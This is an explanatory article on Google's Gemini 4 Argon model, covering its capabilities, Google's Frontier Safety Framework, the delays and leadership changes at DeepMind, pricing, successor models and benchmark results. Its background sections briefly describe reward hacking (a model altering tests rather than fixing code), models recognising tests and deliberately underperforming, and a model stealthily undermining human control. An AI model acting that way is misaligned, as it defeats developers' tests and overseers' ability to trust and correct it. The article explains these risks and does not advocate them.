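# Gemini 4 Argon: Google's release, its test results and its safety record

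## What Gemini 4 Argon is and the terms needed to judge it

Gemini 4 Argon is a large language model from Google and the first of the company's Gemini 4 generation. A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Further training turned this one into an assistant that can answer questions, write software and operate other programs. Google announced it on 30 September 2026 in *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) as a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) for coding, knowledge work and cyber defence. Knowledge work here means office tasks in fields such as finance, law and tax, and cyber defence means finding and repairing flaws in software before attackers use them. Schenck (2026) reported in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* that only a small group of testers had access at first, most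 of them focused on cyber defence. On 13 October Google opened the model to developers and businesses (*Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model*, 2026) and to subscribers on its Pro and Ultra plans (*Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app*, 2026). Reuters, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), described the release as an attempt to regain ground on its rivals OpenAI and Anthropic after months of delays.

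### How the model reads, works and learns

A language model handles text in tokens, which can be single characters, short words or fragments of long ones. Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates a token with about four characters, and 100 tokens with 60 to 80 English words. A 1,000-word newspaper article is therefore about 1,250 to 1,700 tokens. Developers who build on Gemini pay by the token for both what they send and what they receive.

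The context window is the maximum amount of material, measured in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. Argon's holds about a million tokens, or some 1,500 A4 pages according to *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models. A lawyer could put every contract from a mid-sized deal into a window of that size and ask about all of them together. But the code behind Google's Chrome browser runs to roughly 40 million lines, which even at one token a line would be about 40 times the size of the window. A model working on a project that large has to open a few files at a time.

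The output limit is the most tokens a model can produce in a single response, and it can be far smaller than the window. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's most advanced model for complex tasks in February 2026, had a window of a million tokens but could write only about 64,000 at a time, according to the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) from Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Argon's output limit is 1,048,576 tokens, as large as its window, as Yang Liang (杨, 2026) reported in *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*. But the input, the model's working and its answer all share that window, so a user who sends 900,000 tokens of documents leaves fewer than 150,000 for Argon's working and answer.

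A chain of thought is the text a model writes before its answer. Asked how many minutes separate 9:50 and 14:15, a model might write that four hours lead to 13:50 and that 25 minutes remain, then answer "265". Writing these steps takes tokens and time, but it usually helps on hard problems. People or a second program can also check the steps for signs of trouble. How useful that check is depends on whether the steps match the process that produced the answer, and they may not.

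Developers get much of this problem-solving ability through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In programming, the grader is often a set of automatic tests, and code that passes them earns the reward. But training strengthens whatever scores well, which may not be what the developer intended. If a model can earn the reward by altering the tests instead of fixing the faulty code, training can reinforce that behaviour, which researchers call reward hacking.

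An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a browser. An agent asked to fix a fault on a website might search the code, change a file, load the page, read the error message and try again, without a person stepping in. Much of what Google promises for Argon is work of this kind. An agent's mistakes can be more serious than a chatbot's, because an agent can delete a file itself rather than only give bad advice about deleting it.

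### Benchmarks and composite indexes

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. If it consists of 200 programming problems and a model's code passes the tests on 130 of them, the model scores 65%. The same model can score higher or lower depending on how long the tester lets it think, which tools it has and how many tries it gets, so two scores are comparable only if the testers ran both models under similar conditions. Artificial Analysis, for example, labels its results for Argon "high", after the setting it used.

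A composite index combines several benchmarks into one score. Version 4.3.2 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index uses ten evaluations, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and SciCode, a set of programming problems from scientific research. The Vals Index covers finance, coding, legal and tax work. A single score makes models easy to rank but doesn't show where each is strong or weak. If two tests are weighted equally, a model that scores 90 on coding and 50 on legal work ties with one that scores 70 on both, though a law firm would have reason to prefer the second. The choice of tests can also change the ranking. Google reported that Argon placed first on the Vals Index, while Artificial Analysis ranked it eighth among 223 models on its own index.

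### Model cards and safety reports

Google publishes two main documents about how it designed and tested a model like Argon. The shorter is the model card, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* describes as a simple, structured overview of how the company designed and evaluated the model. Cards also cover known limitations and safety performance. Google may revise them after release, so a card's date matters. Argon's card is dated 13 October, the day of the general release.

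Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than ninety pages and is longer than the card. It contains the full results of the company's safety evaluations and its plans for reducing the risks, while the card has only a summary. The report covers the safeguards around the model, tests for dangerous abilities, attempts to get past the safeguards, and an assessment of whether the model cheats or oversteps its instructions. Several chapters have a section on testing by outside parties.

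Fortune (2025) reported in April 2025 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, apparently breaking promises to the US government and international bodies. Those promises included the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google signed at a summit in Seoul. A model card or report published on the day of release is therefore notable, though it is still the company's account of its own product.

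### How the Frontier Safety Framework works

The safety report follows Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a set of rules that Google wrote for itself. The framework, now in version 3.1, covers severe risks in four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and AI that speeds up AI research or escapes human control. The name of the last area includes the term "misalignment", which means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

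The main threshold in each area is the Critical Capability Level (CCL), the point at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In April 2026 Google added a lower threshold, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), for harm that is significant but less than severe. According to an update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), Google did this to spot less extreme risks sooner. So far, only two of the four areas have a TCL.

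| Area | Tracked Capability Level (lower) | Critical Capability Level (upper) | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks with significant harm | Helps the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber attacks | None | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
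| Harmful manipulation | None | Can systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm on a severe scale (exploratory) | 2+ |
| AI research and misalignment | Has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that Google cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control | Acceleration: use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | 3 |
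| | | Automation: can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | 4 |

The last column refers to a scale from the research institute RAND that rates how well a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are protected. Anyone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards. Google extended the scale with Level 2+, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

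To test for cyber attack risks, for example, Google runs "early warning evaluations" before the first outside release of a new frontier model. These tests are built around specific ways an attacker might use the model. The testers try to give the model the tools and computing power a real attacker would supply, because it may look weaker than it is without them. Google also sets an alert threshold somewhat below the CCL to allow for progress between rounds of testing. If a model crosses that threshold, Google examines it more closely and prepares a response plan, which usually means adding safeguards.

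If the model has reached the CCL itself, Google must also make a safety case before a general release. A safety case is a structured argument, open to assessment, that safeguards have reduced the severe risk to an acceptable level. For a model with strong hacking skills, the argument might combine evidence that the model refuses harmful requests with evidence that jailbreaks, inputs designed to get past refusals, rarely work. An internal governance body then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Reaching a TCL also leads to safeguards and a review of the remaining risk, but not a safety case.

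A model can therefore reach a threshold and still go on sale. A finding that it has *not* reached one often matters more, because under the framework Google then treats the risk in that area as acceptable without further argument. Google may also skip the full assessment before giving a model to a few trusted testers, provided the governance body accepts the risk.

Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective. In weighing the risk of misuse, the company may consider what other publicly available models can do. If a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google can argue that releasing its own adds little danger. That is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all. Google also makes no firm commitment to inform governments when a model has reached a CCL and poses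 an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. It says only that it "aims" to share relevant information with them.

As in the table, the number of thresholds in the Argon safety report varies by risk. Google assessed the model against both thresholds for CBRN weapons and for what it calls loss of control, but only the upper one for cyber attacks and manipulation.

### The kinds of evidence and their usual weaknesses

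Google's own benchmark results are the most detailed figures on what Argon can do, but Google sells the model and chose the tests, the settings and the rival models to compare it with.

Outside testers do not have that interest, but their rankings still depend on which tasks they picked and how they ran the model. A public benchmark also becomes less useful once its questions appear in training data.

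A company's internal usage figures describe real work, but they rarely come with a comparison group. When engineers submit more code after adopting a new model, it is therefore hard to tell whether the cause is the model, pressure from managers to use it, or a habit of splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

User reports can reveal faults that no benchmark covers, such as an agent that gives up halfway through a long job. But the people who write them are seldom typical. Delighted and angry users post more than contented ones, and the developer picks the customers who appear in a launch announcement.

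A safety test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, such as planning a working attack, but not that it lacks one. If a tester fails to elicit the ability, the model may lack it, the tester may not have tried hard enough, or the model may have recognised the test and held back. Google's safety report on Argon has a separate section on the last possibility, which it calls "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance", in its CBRN chapter.

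## The delays before the release

When Google opened Argon to developers in October, Reuters wrote, in text carried by Slashdot, that the release came after "months of delays and a leadership shakeup" at DeepMind. The delayed model was Gemini 3.5 Pro, a flagship that Google promised in May 2026. Google missed its own dates for that model all summer and had dropped it by the time it announced Argon. Google's July post about Gemini 4 set no release date, so Argon is not known to have missed a deadline.

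### From the lead to missed deadlines

Google had led its rivals less than a year earlier. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reported for Fortune that Gemini 3 outperformed all its rivals in late 2025 and that OpenAI declared a "code red" in response. Google had declared its own "code red" in 2022, after the launch of ChatGPT.

New releases from Anthropic and OpenAI soon put Google behind again, according to *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026), a Reuters investigation based on seven people who knew about Gemini's development. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 and no other flagship until Argon in the autumn. By April Anthropic was showing a preview of Claude Mythos, a powerful new model. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told hundreds of employees at a meeting that month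 that DeepMind had to move faster, one of Cai's sources said.

Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro in May at I/O, its annual developer conference, and said it would ship in June. The model was supposed to compete with Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It missed the June target and then a date in mid-July. By 10 August, Nolan had counted three missed deadlines, though her article gives dates for only those two.

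Press reports differ on how late the model was. On 21 July, Reuters' *Google updates lightweight Gemini models, but flagship still delayed* (2026) put the delay at several weeks. Bloomberg had reported the week before that the model was months behind schedule, according to Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026). Reuters and Bloomberg may have been counting from different dates, since Google's internal schedule could have been earlier than its public one. Two of Cai's sources said in August that Google had delayed the flagship by two months.

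Google still released smaller models. On 21 July it introduced three in its Flash line, which is built for speed and low cost. The strongest, Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored 49% on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, compared with 37% for its predecessor. Another, 3.5 Flash Cyber, was for cyber defence, and Google limited it to governments and trusted partners, much as it first limited Argon to selected testers. Gemini 3.7 Flash followed in August, according to Google's *The latest AI news we announced in August 2026* (2026).

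### What Google disclosed about training Gemini 4

Google's July announcement, *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber*, also mentioned bigger models. It said that Gemini 3.5 Pro was in testing with partners and would be broadly available "as soon as it's ready", and that Google had started its "most ambitious pre-training run yet, for Gemini 4". Pre-training is the first, long stage of training, which produces a base model.

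A day later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the next generation of frontier models would need "much larger base models", The Decoder reported. Google was training Gemini 4 to meet that need. A larger model has more weights and can usually learn more from its training data, but it needs more computing power for each answer. When Google announced Argon, a spokesperson confirmed to Reuters that it was larger than the earlier Pro models, according to Geo News' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026), which doesn't give their sizes.

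Pre-training had already begun by 21 July, 71 days before Google announced the model on 30 September and 84 days before the general release on 13 October. Between 21 July and the announcement, Google had to finish pre-training, do the later training and complete whatever safety tests it ran before giving the first outsiders access.

The true figure could be much higher, because the run had already started by the time of the post, which doesn't give a start date. The post also doesn't name Argon. Argon is the first Gemini 4 model and probably came out of that run, but Google could have trained more than one base model for the generation. It's also unclear when pre-training ended. In early August Hassabis, then still head of DeepMind, wrote of "great progress" on Gemini 4, which could describe a run that was half finished or nearly done. Developers can also test intermediate versions while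 training continues, so the stages may have overlapped.

The missing start date matters most for judging the safety work. If the run began in mid-July, Google had only a few weeks to test a finished model before giving it to outsiders, but it had much longer if the run began in the spring.

### The change of leadership at DeepMind

On 5 August, while Gemini 3.5 Pro was still unreleased, Google announced that Demis Hassabis would stop running DeepMind, the laboratory he co-founded, day to day. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He would also continue to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company.

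Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over. He became a senior vice president reporting to Pichai but did not receive Hassabis's title of chief executive. He is responsible for developing the Gemini models, frontier research, and the teams behind the Gemini app and the developer products. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that he would have the final say on major DeepMind decisions, according to 智东西's *谷歌大调整内幕* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Reuters investigation.

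Other senior people did leave. Pichai said in his memo that Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist, was leaving Google after 27 years to start a company with Sanjay Ghemawat, another veteran engineer. Google would be a founding investor. Constantin (2026) noticed in *Google DeepMind shakeup* that the website of the new company, Discovery Loop, listed two more founders: Quoc Le, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, and Oriol Vinyals. Dean and Vinyals were technical co-leads of Gemini. Noam Shazeer, another co-lead, had left for OpenAI in June. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, left for Anthropic the same week. A Google spokesperson told Nolan that people regularly move between technology companies.

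For Gemini, the change at the top was smaller than the headlines suggested. Google had already made Kavukcuoglu its chief AI architect in June 2025, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). Five of Cai's sources said he had overseen model development for more than a year. Two said that Hassabis had handed the management of Gemini to his deputies soon after starting the project in 2023. Peers wrote in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that the news "doesn't mean much". Hassabis wrote in his memo that the models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leads, "as they have been for a while". If these accounts are right, the reshuffle gave more power to the executive who was already in charge of Gemini when 3.5 Pro fell behind.

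The clearer change was to DeepMind's independence. At a meeting on 6 August, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told staff that several nontechnical teams would move into Google's corporate structure, two of Cai's sources said. Three DeepMind engineers described to Nolan a shift of power from London, where the lab began, to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, where Kavukcuoglu works. A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy, and that much of its leadership, including Hassabis, would stay in London.

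### Google's standing in the summer of 2026

By August there was little doubt that Google's released models had fallen behind. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Gemini 3.6 Flash was the strongest model Google had shipped. It ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories on his company's index. He said the gap was significant on benchmarks for coding agents. Google's spokesperson acknowledged that the company needed to improve at coding and agent tasks.

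That comparison set a small, cheap Google model against other companies' best models because Google had no newer flagship to offer. It therefore covers what customers could buy in August, which was not necessarily the best DeepMind could build. Two of Cai's anonymous sources said that the unreleased flagship still lagged in areas such as coding in Google's own tests.

That month SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, went further and declared that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier AI laboratory, according to DeepTech深科技's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026). A few months without a flagship model are weak evidence for that judgement, which covered the laboratory's prospects as well as its products, and the outside rankings of Argon are a better test of it.

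On the July earnings call, Pichai had rejected the idea that Google was losing ground. He said that new models would arrive almost monthly and that "people will be pleased" with Gemini 4, according to The Next Web's *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters*. As evidence of demand, he said that developers and businesses were putting 22 billion tokens a minute through Gemini models. In his published remarks, *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026), he reported that cloud revenue had grown 82% in a year.

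These numbers show that Google was selling a great deal of AI and computing power, but a company can do that without having the most capable model. Pichai said that customers liked the Flash models for their mix of performance and cost. Reuters also noticed that, in the months before Argon, Google's messaging had moved from Gemini's cutting-edge abilities to its cost advantage, Geo News reported. Hill-Smith thought Google could do very well even if it stayed behind, since it also owns the chips, the cloud business and the applications. He said having the best model is "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic.

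### Explanations for the delay

Weak coding is the best-supported explanation. Reuters and Fortune both heard it from people with inside knowledge, and Google conceded the weakness, though not that it had caused the delay. One of Nolan's engineers traced the problem to the summer of 2025. Google was then preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while its rivals worked on coding and agents. That choice hurt Google more over the following year, because companies began to build general office products on their coding tools. Anthropic's Cowork, for example, uses the technology behind its programming agent, Claude Code, to organise files and draft documents for people who don't write code.

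It is less certain why coding got too little attention. Four of Cai's sources blamed long-standing structural problems, according to 财联社's *谷歌AI急了！从创始人下场督战到DeepMind大洗牌，Gemini能否实现突围？* (2026), which summarizes the Reuters report. They said coding lacked resources because computing power was short and Gemini's leaders disagreed. They also said Google's internal processes were slower than those of its more nimble competitors.

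Part of this account has on-the-record support. Pichai told investors that Google was "supply constrained", though he was talking about meeting demand and presented it as a sign of momentum. Google's cloud division and DeepMind both need the company's own AI chips, and another of Cai's sources described tension between them over how to divide the chips. A chip that serves a cloud customer can't train Gemini at the same time, so strong sales may have made the shortage worse for the researchers. Nobody has shown whether the shortage delayed 3.5 Pro, or by how much. Only anonymous sources have described the disagreements among Gemini's leaders.

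Dean and Vinyals left in August, after the June and July dates had passed, so their departures cannot have caused those delays. Shazeer's may have contributed, since he left in the month Google was supposed to ship. The delays may also have led people to leave. Employees told Nolan that people were leaving partly out of frustration at being behind, as well as for rivals' money and for shares in companies about to go public. An engineer who had been working 60-hour weeks said that constant crunch time leads to burnout.

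Some of the commentary was guesswork. Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription service Every, wrote that Hassabis cared more about other research, such as world models (systems that learn to predict how an environment will change), than about competing in coding. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) quoted him among several critics. Shipper may be right about Hassabis's interests, but they can hardly explain much of the delay if Hassabis had stopped managing Gemini years earlier. Staff complained to Nolan that Hassabis was rarely seen around the Gemini team. Google replied that he was often in the London office and regularly visited Mountain View.

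There is also no proof that Google replaced Hassabis because of the delays. Axios noted that the company did not link the two. Pichai wrote in his memo that he and Hassabis had discussed the new role for a long time, and that it would let Hassabis concentrate on artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches human ability in all areas. But Pichai also wrote that Google had to "accelerate all this work" and was focused on areas where it needed to improve. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan that the trouble with the models "might have" sped up the shift of power, which is a reasonable guess.

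Brin no longer holds an executive post, but one of Cai's sources said he used his influence as a co-founder to steer resources towards his own remedy, recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself without human help. By November, according to DeepTech深科技, DeepMind's new head was crediting the same approach for Gemini's recovery. He was describing the success of his own programme, and the claim does not explain why 3.5 Pro was late.

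Google has said little about why it dropped 3.5 Pro. On the day it announced Argon, a spokesperson told Reuters only that the company no longer planned to release the model. Pichai's remark about larger base models suggests that Google doubted a model of the old Pro size could catch up. A simpler possibility is that Gemini 4 was ready by late September, and Google had little reason to launch an older model beside it.

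## Access, price and place in the Gemini 4 family

Argon was Google's leading model for only a few weeks. Google opened it to paying customers on 13 October 2026 and announced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on 28 October. On 1 December, Google doubled Argon's price and gave developers two weeks' notice that Carbon would replace it.

### Who could use Argon, and when

On 30 September, Kavukcuoglu said only that Argon was "rolling out soon". The first users were selected testers, most of them cyber defenders of the kind Google vets through its Fairwind Program. Two days later, Aleinikov (2026) called this stage a "gated preview" in *Gemini 4 Argon on Vertex AI* and quoted a price. Everyone else had to use older models, of which the newest Pro version was Gemini 3.1 Pro from February. Google still labelled that model a preview, as the developer site EveryDev.ai complained in *Gemini 4 Argon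 is for cyber defenders only*.

The general release came 13 days after the announcement. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* lists who got the model and where:

| Who | Where they could use Argon from 13 October |
|---|---|
| Developers and businesses | The paid API, through Google AI Studio or Google's cloud platform |
| Google AI Ultra subscribers | Antigravity, the Gemini app and AI Mode in Search |
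| Google AI Pro subscribers | The Gemini app and AI Mode in Search |

An API lets other companies' software send requests to a model. Antigravity is Google's program for writing software with agents, and AI Mode is the part of Google Search that answers in conversation. Riley (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon reaches Gemini app Pro and Ultra subscribers*, reported that the Gemini app gained a tasks mode on the same day.

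All of these routes cost money, except for an offer to 10,000 scientists, who could apply for six free months of Antigravity's highest usage tier. Other people who didn't pay could use only Google's smaller models. Shortly before Argon's release, Google's price list for developers included free use of Flash models such as Gemini 3.8 Flash, but not of the Pro model. Free users also have less privacy, because Google uses what they send to improve its products, which it does not do with paying customers' material. Free users got their first Gemini 4 model on 12 November, when Google released the smaller Hydrogen.

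### What Argon costs

Argon's introductory price was $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Google said from the start that this price would last until 30 November and then double. The 1 December entry in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of Google's change log, confirms the new rates of $4 and $20. Output tokens include the model's chain of thought as well as its answer, so customers pay for both.

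The price rose because a discount ended. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* says that customers received the introductory price as credits worth half of their net spending. The discount did not apply to Argon Cyber Permissive, the version for approved cyber defenders, which already cost $4 and $20 before December.

Cached input is 95% cheaper than new input. It cost $0.10 per million tokens before December and has cost $0.20 since. The discount matters most for agents. An agent fixing a bug may call the model dozens of times, and each call usually resends the instructions, the files and the record of earlier steps. Over a whole run, the total input can far exceed the context window, but most of it is billed at the cached rate because Google's service has already processed it.

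Take a run with 2 million input tokens, 80% of them cached, and 100,000 output tokens:

| Part of the run | Tokens | Cost until 30 November | Cost from 1 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 400,000 | $0.80 | $1.60 |
| Cached input | 1,600,000 | $0.16 | $0.32 |
| Output | 100,000 | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| Total | 2,100,000 | $1.96 | $3.92 |

Output makes up less than 5% of the tokens but about half of the bill. Without the cache, the same run would have cost $5 at the introductory price, more than it costs with the cache at the doubled price. A developer who puts the repeated material first in each request can therefore save more than the December increase added.

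These totals leave out any fee for storing the cache. Google Cloud lists no charge for writing to Argon's cache, but Google can charge separately for storage. For the third-generation Pro model, it charges $4.50 per million tokens per hour.

Other options move the price up or down:

- Customers who can wait pay half. Google's Deferred tier aims to finish a job within 24 hours, and there the example run still costs $1.96 after the increase.
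- Priority service costs 80% more than the standard rate, or $7.20 and $36 since December.
- Requests that do not use Google's global endpoint, for example because a customer wants to keep its data in one region, cost 10% more.
- Google Search queries are free up to 5,000 a month and then cost $14 per thousand. A research agent that runs 100 searches beyond the free allowance adds $1.40 to its bill.

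Whether Argon is more expensive than its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, depends on the length of the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens, and $4 and $18 for longer ones. Argon has a single rate for all lengths. At its introductory price, Argon was never more expensive than 3.1 Pro, and it cost about half as much for long prompts. Since December, Argon has cost twice as much as 3.1 Pro for input and two-thirds more for output on short prompts. On long prompts, the input price is the same and output costs 11% more, so a law firm that loads hundreds of contracts at once would pay only slightly more for Argon.

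Measured costs per task are better than list prices for comparing what models cost to use, because one model may need several times as many tokens as another for the same job.

### The million-token output limit

Argon's output limit is about a million tokens, 16 times the 65,536 that Google's *Gemini models* lists for Gemini 3 Pro. By Google's conversion, Gemini 3 Pro's limit is roughly 40,000 to 50,000 English words and Argon's is 630,000 to 840,000.

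The limit covers the model's reasoning and tool calls as well as its answer, so the increase is useful even though few people want an answer that long. On a hard problem, the reasoning can be much longer than the answer. Under the old limit, a model that used 60,000 tokens for reasoning had only about 5,000 left for the code or report the user had asked for.

Hydrogen and Neon, two later models in the family, can produce a long response in segments, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). The model writes a segment of up to 65,536 tokens, and the developer's software can then use a "continuation token" to extend the response with further segments. Google calls this a long decode. Sixteen full segments would reach the limit, but the input counts toward the same total, so there is room for slightly fewer. Argon very probably works the same way, because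 it has the same API format as Carbon, which also uses continuation tokens.

A developer who ignores this feature may therefore see little change. A comparison of Gemini's token limits by ai-toolbox.co (2026) gives Carbon's output limit as 65,536 tokens "by default"; the larger limit is available to software that requests it.

Long responses are also expensive. A million-token response cost $10 at Argon's first price and now costs $20, excluding input. Google normally charges only for successful requests, but since 13 November, if the connection times out during a response of more than 32,000 tokens, the customer still pays for all the tokens that can be retrieved. A job that breaks off after 900,000 tokens could cost $18 and leave the customer with an unfinished answer.

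### Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon

Google released three more general-purpose Gemini 4 models within nine days in November. The table gives their prices since 1 December and the cost of the same example run on each model.

| Model | General release | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Example run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argon | 13 October | $4 | $20 | $3.92 |
| Carbon | 10 November | $4 | $20 | $3.92 |
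| Neon | 18 November | $3 | $15 | $2.94 |
| Hydrogen | 12 November | $1.50 | $7.50 | $1.47 |

The figures in the last column are accurate only if every model uses the same number of tokens, which is unlikely. From 12 January 2027, Google will also charge 1.25 times the normal input price for writing to the cache with Neon and Hydrogen.

**Carbon** is the model for the hardest and longest tasks. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced it on 28 October as "our strongest model", with particular strengths in cybersecurity and "long horizon" work, meaning tasks that take an agent many steps. Google released it in stages, as it had Argon. At first, only cyber defenders in the Fairwind Program had access, while Google gathered feedback and adjusted the safeguards (Franzen, 2026, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*). Thirteen days later, the same interval as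 for Argon, Google opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Its introductory price was the same as Argon's and ended on the same day.

**Hydrogen** is for routine work. *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) calls it "our daily driver for agentic workflows". It replaces Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Google says it finishes tasks 2.5 times as fast and makes less than a fifth as many fabricated claims (Rojas, 2026, *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen for everyday coding tasks*). It is the only one of the four models that Google released to everyone, including people who use the Gemini app, Search or the API without paying. Hydrogen was 25% cheaper than Argon at its launch, and more than 60% cheaper once Argon's discount ended. It still costs twice as much as 3.8 Flash, which is also discounted until the end of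 the year.

**Neon** sits between Hydrogen and the two most expensive models, and is available only to paying customers. In *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) offered "frontier-level intelligence" for complex coding and analysis "at a lower cost". For its first 12 days, Neon was no cheaper per token than Carbon and Argon, which were still on sale at $2 and $10. It may have cost less per task even then if it used fewer tokens, and Google recommends it to customers who want faster responses and lower token use. Since December, it has also been 25% cheaper per token.

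### Argon's place after Carbon

For a few weeks, Google appeared likely to keep both Argon and Carbon as top models. ai-toolbox.co described Carbon as a model that "joins Argon", and Rojas wrote in mid-November that Google reserved both for deep, long tasks.

Google's descriptions already suggested that Carbon would replace Argon. In October Google had recommended Argon for complex tasks in coding, finance, law, cybersecurity and science, and in November Google Cloud described Carbon as its frontier model for complex tasks in the same five fields. Offering both at the same price makes sense only if each is better at something, and Google had named no task for which customers should prefer Argon. When Google added an option to Antigravity that splits a task between a strong model and a cheap one, its *Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Orchestrator* presented Carbon, not Argon, as the model to pair with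 Hydrogen.

Google deprecated Argon in its change log on 1 December, meaning that the model still works but developers should stop relying on it. From 15 December they will not be able to select it in AI Studio, and Google will send all API requests for Argon to Carbon and charge Carbon's rates. On 3 December Google added a feature for changing a model's instructions during a conversation, and listed Carbon, Neon and Hydrogen, but not Argon, as the Gemini 4 models that support it.

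Argon will have been generally available to developers for 63 days, the first 49 at half price. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, was already out in April 2025 and kept working until 1 December 2026. Its users got four weeks' notice, twice as much as Argon's users got.

The switch should be easy for most developers. The two models have the same API format, prices and usage limits, so software written for Argon will keep running. Google warns that Carbon can use more thinking tokens on complex tasks, which makes it slower. The extra tokens may also raise the bill. If Carbon wrote 150,000 output tokens in the example run instead of 100,000, the cost would go from $3.92 to $4.92. Google advises developers to check their settings for thinking, maximum output and how long their software waits for a reply.

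Argon's future outside the developer API is less clear. On 16 November, Google Cloud still listed Argon and its version for cyber defenders among the models for its Deferred tier, and the December notice covers only the standard model. According to ai-toolbox.co, only Ultra subscribers get Carbon in the Gemini app, so if Google also removes Argon from the app without changing that rule, subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan would lose their strongest model.

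Reuters fairly called Argon a "flagship" on 13 October, but the description was out of date within a month. Franzen was already calling Argon the "previous flagship" on 28 October, though most customers couldn't yet use Carbon. They could from 10 November, and Google's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available for developers* (2026) again described Carbon as "our strongest model". Argon is now superseded, and Google is withdrawing it.

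The withdrawal also affects anyone who wants to check Argon's test results. After 14 December, a tester who sends a benchmark to Argon through the developer API will get Carbon's answers.

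## Google's own benchmark results

Google published two tables comparing Argon with its rivals, one with the announcement on 30 September and a slightly longer one for the general release on 13 October. The October table includes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Press reports on the September table quote figures for the same three models. Argon has the top score on most rows of both tables. Its largest leads are in legal work and very long documents. In programming, it narrowly won two tests and lost two others by about ten points.

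### The scores

The figures below are Google's. The October figures appear in a French article, Actu Alt Plus' *Gemini 4 Argon benchmark* (2026). Three Chinese articles cover the September table: 字母榜's *谷歌推出了个“做题家”* (2026), 华尔街见闻's *谷歌推出新旗舰模型Gemini 4 Argon，多项指标登顶基准测试榜单* (2026) and IT之家's *谷歌最前沿AI模型* (2026). Argon's scores match wherever the French and Chinese articles report the same test.

| Test | Task | Argon (%) | Rivals (%) |
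|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Long software engineering jobs | 77.9 | Opus 5.5 74.2, Astra 74.1 |
| Vibe Code Bench | Building an application from a description in plain language | 91.9 | Best rival 90.3 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Software engineering | 55.0 | Astra 65.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Agent work at the command line | 57.4 | Opus 5.5 66.4, Astra 58.2 |
| Vals Index | Finance, coding, legal and tax work | 68.9 | Opus 5.5 67.0, Astra 63.1 |
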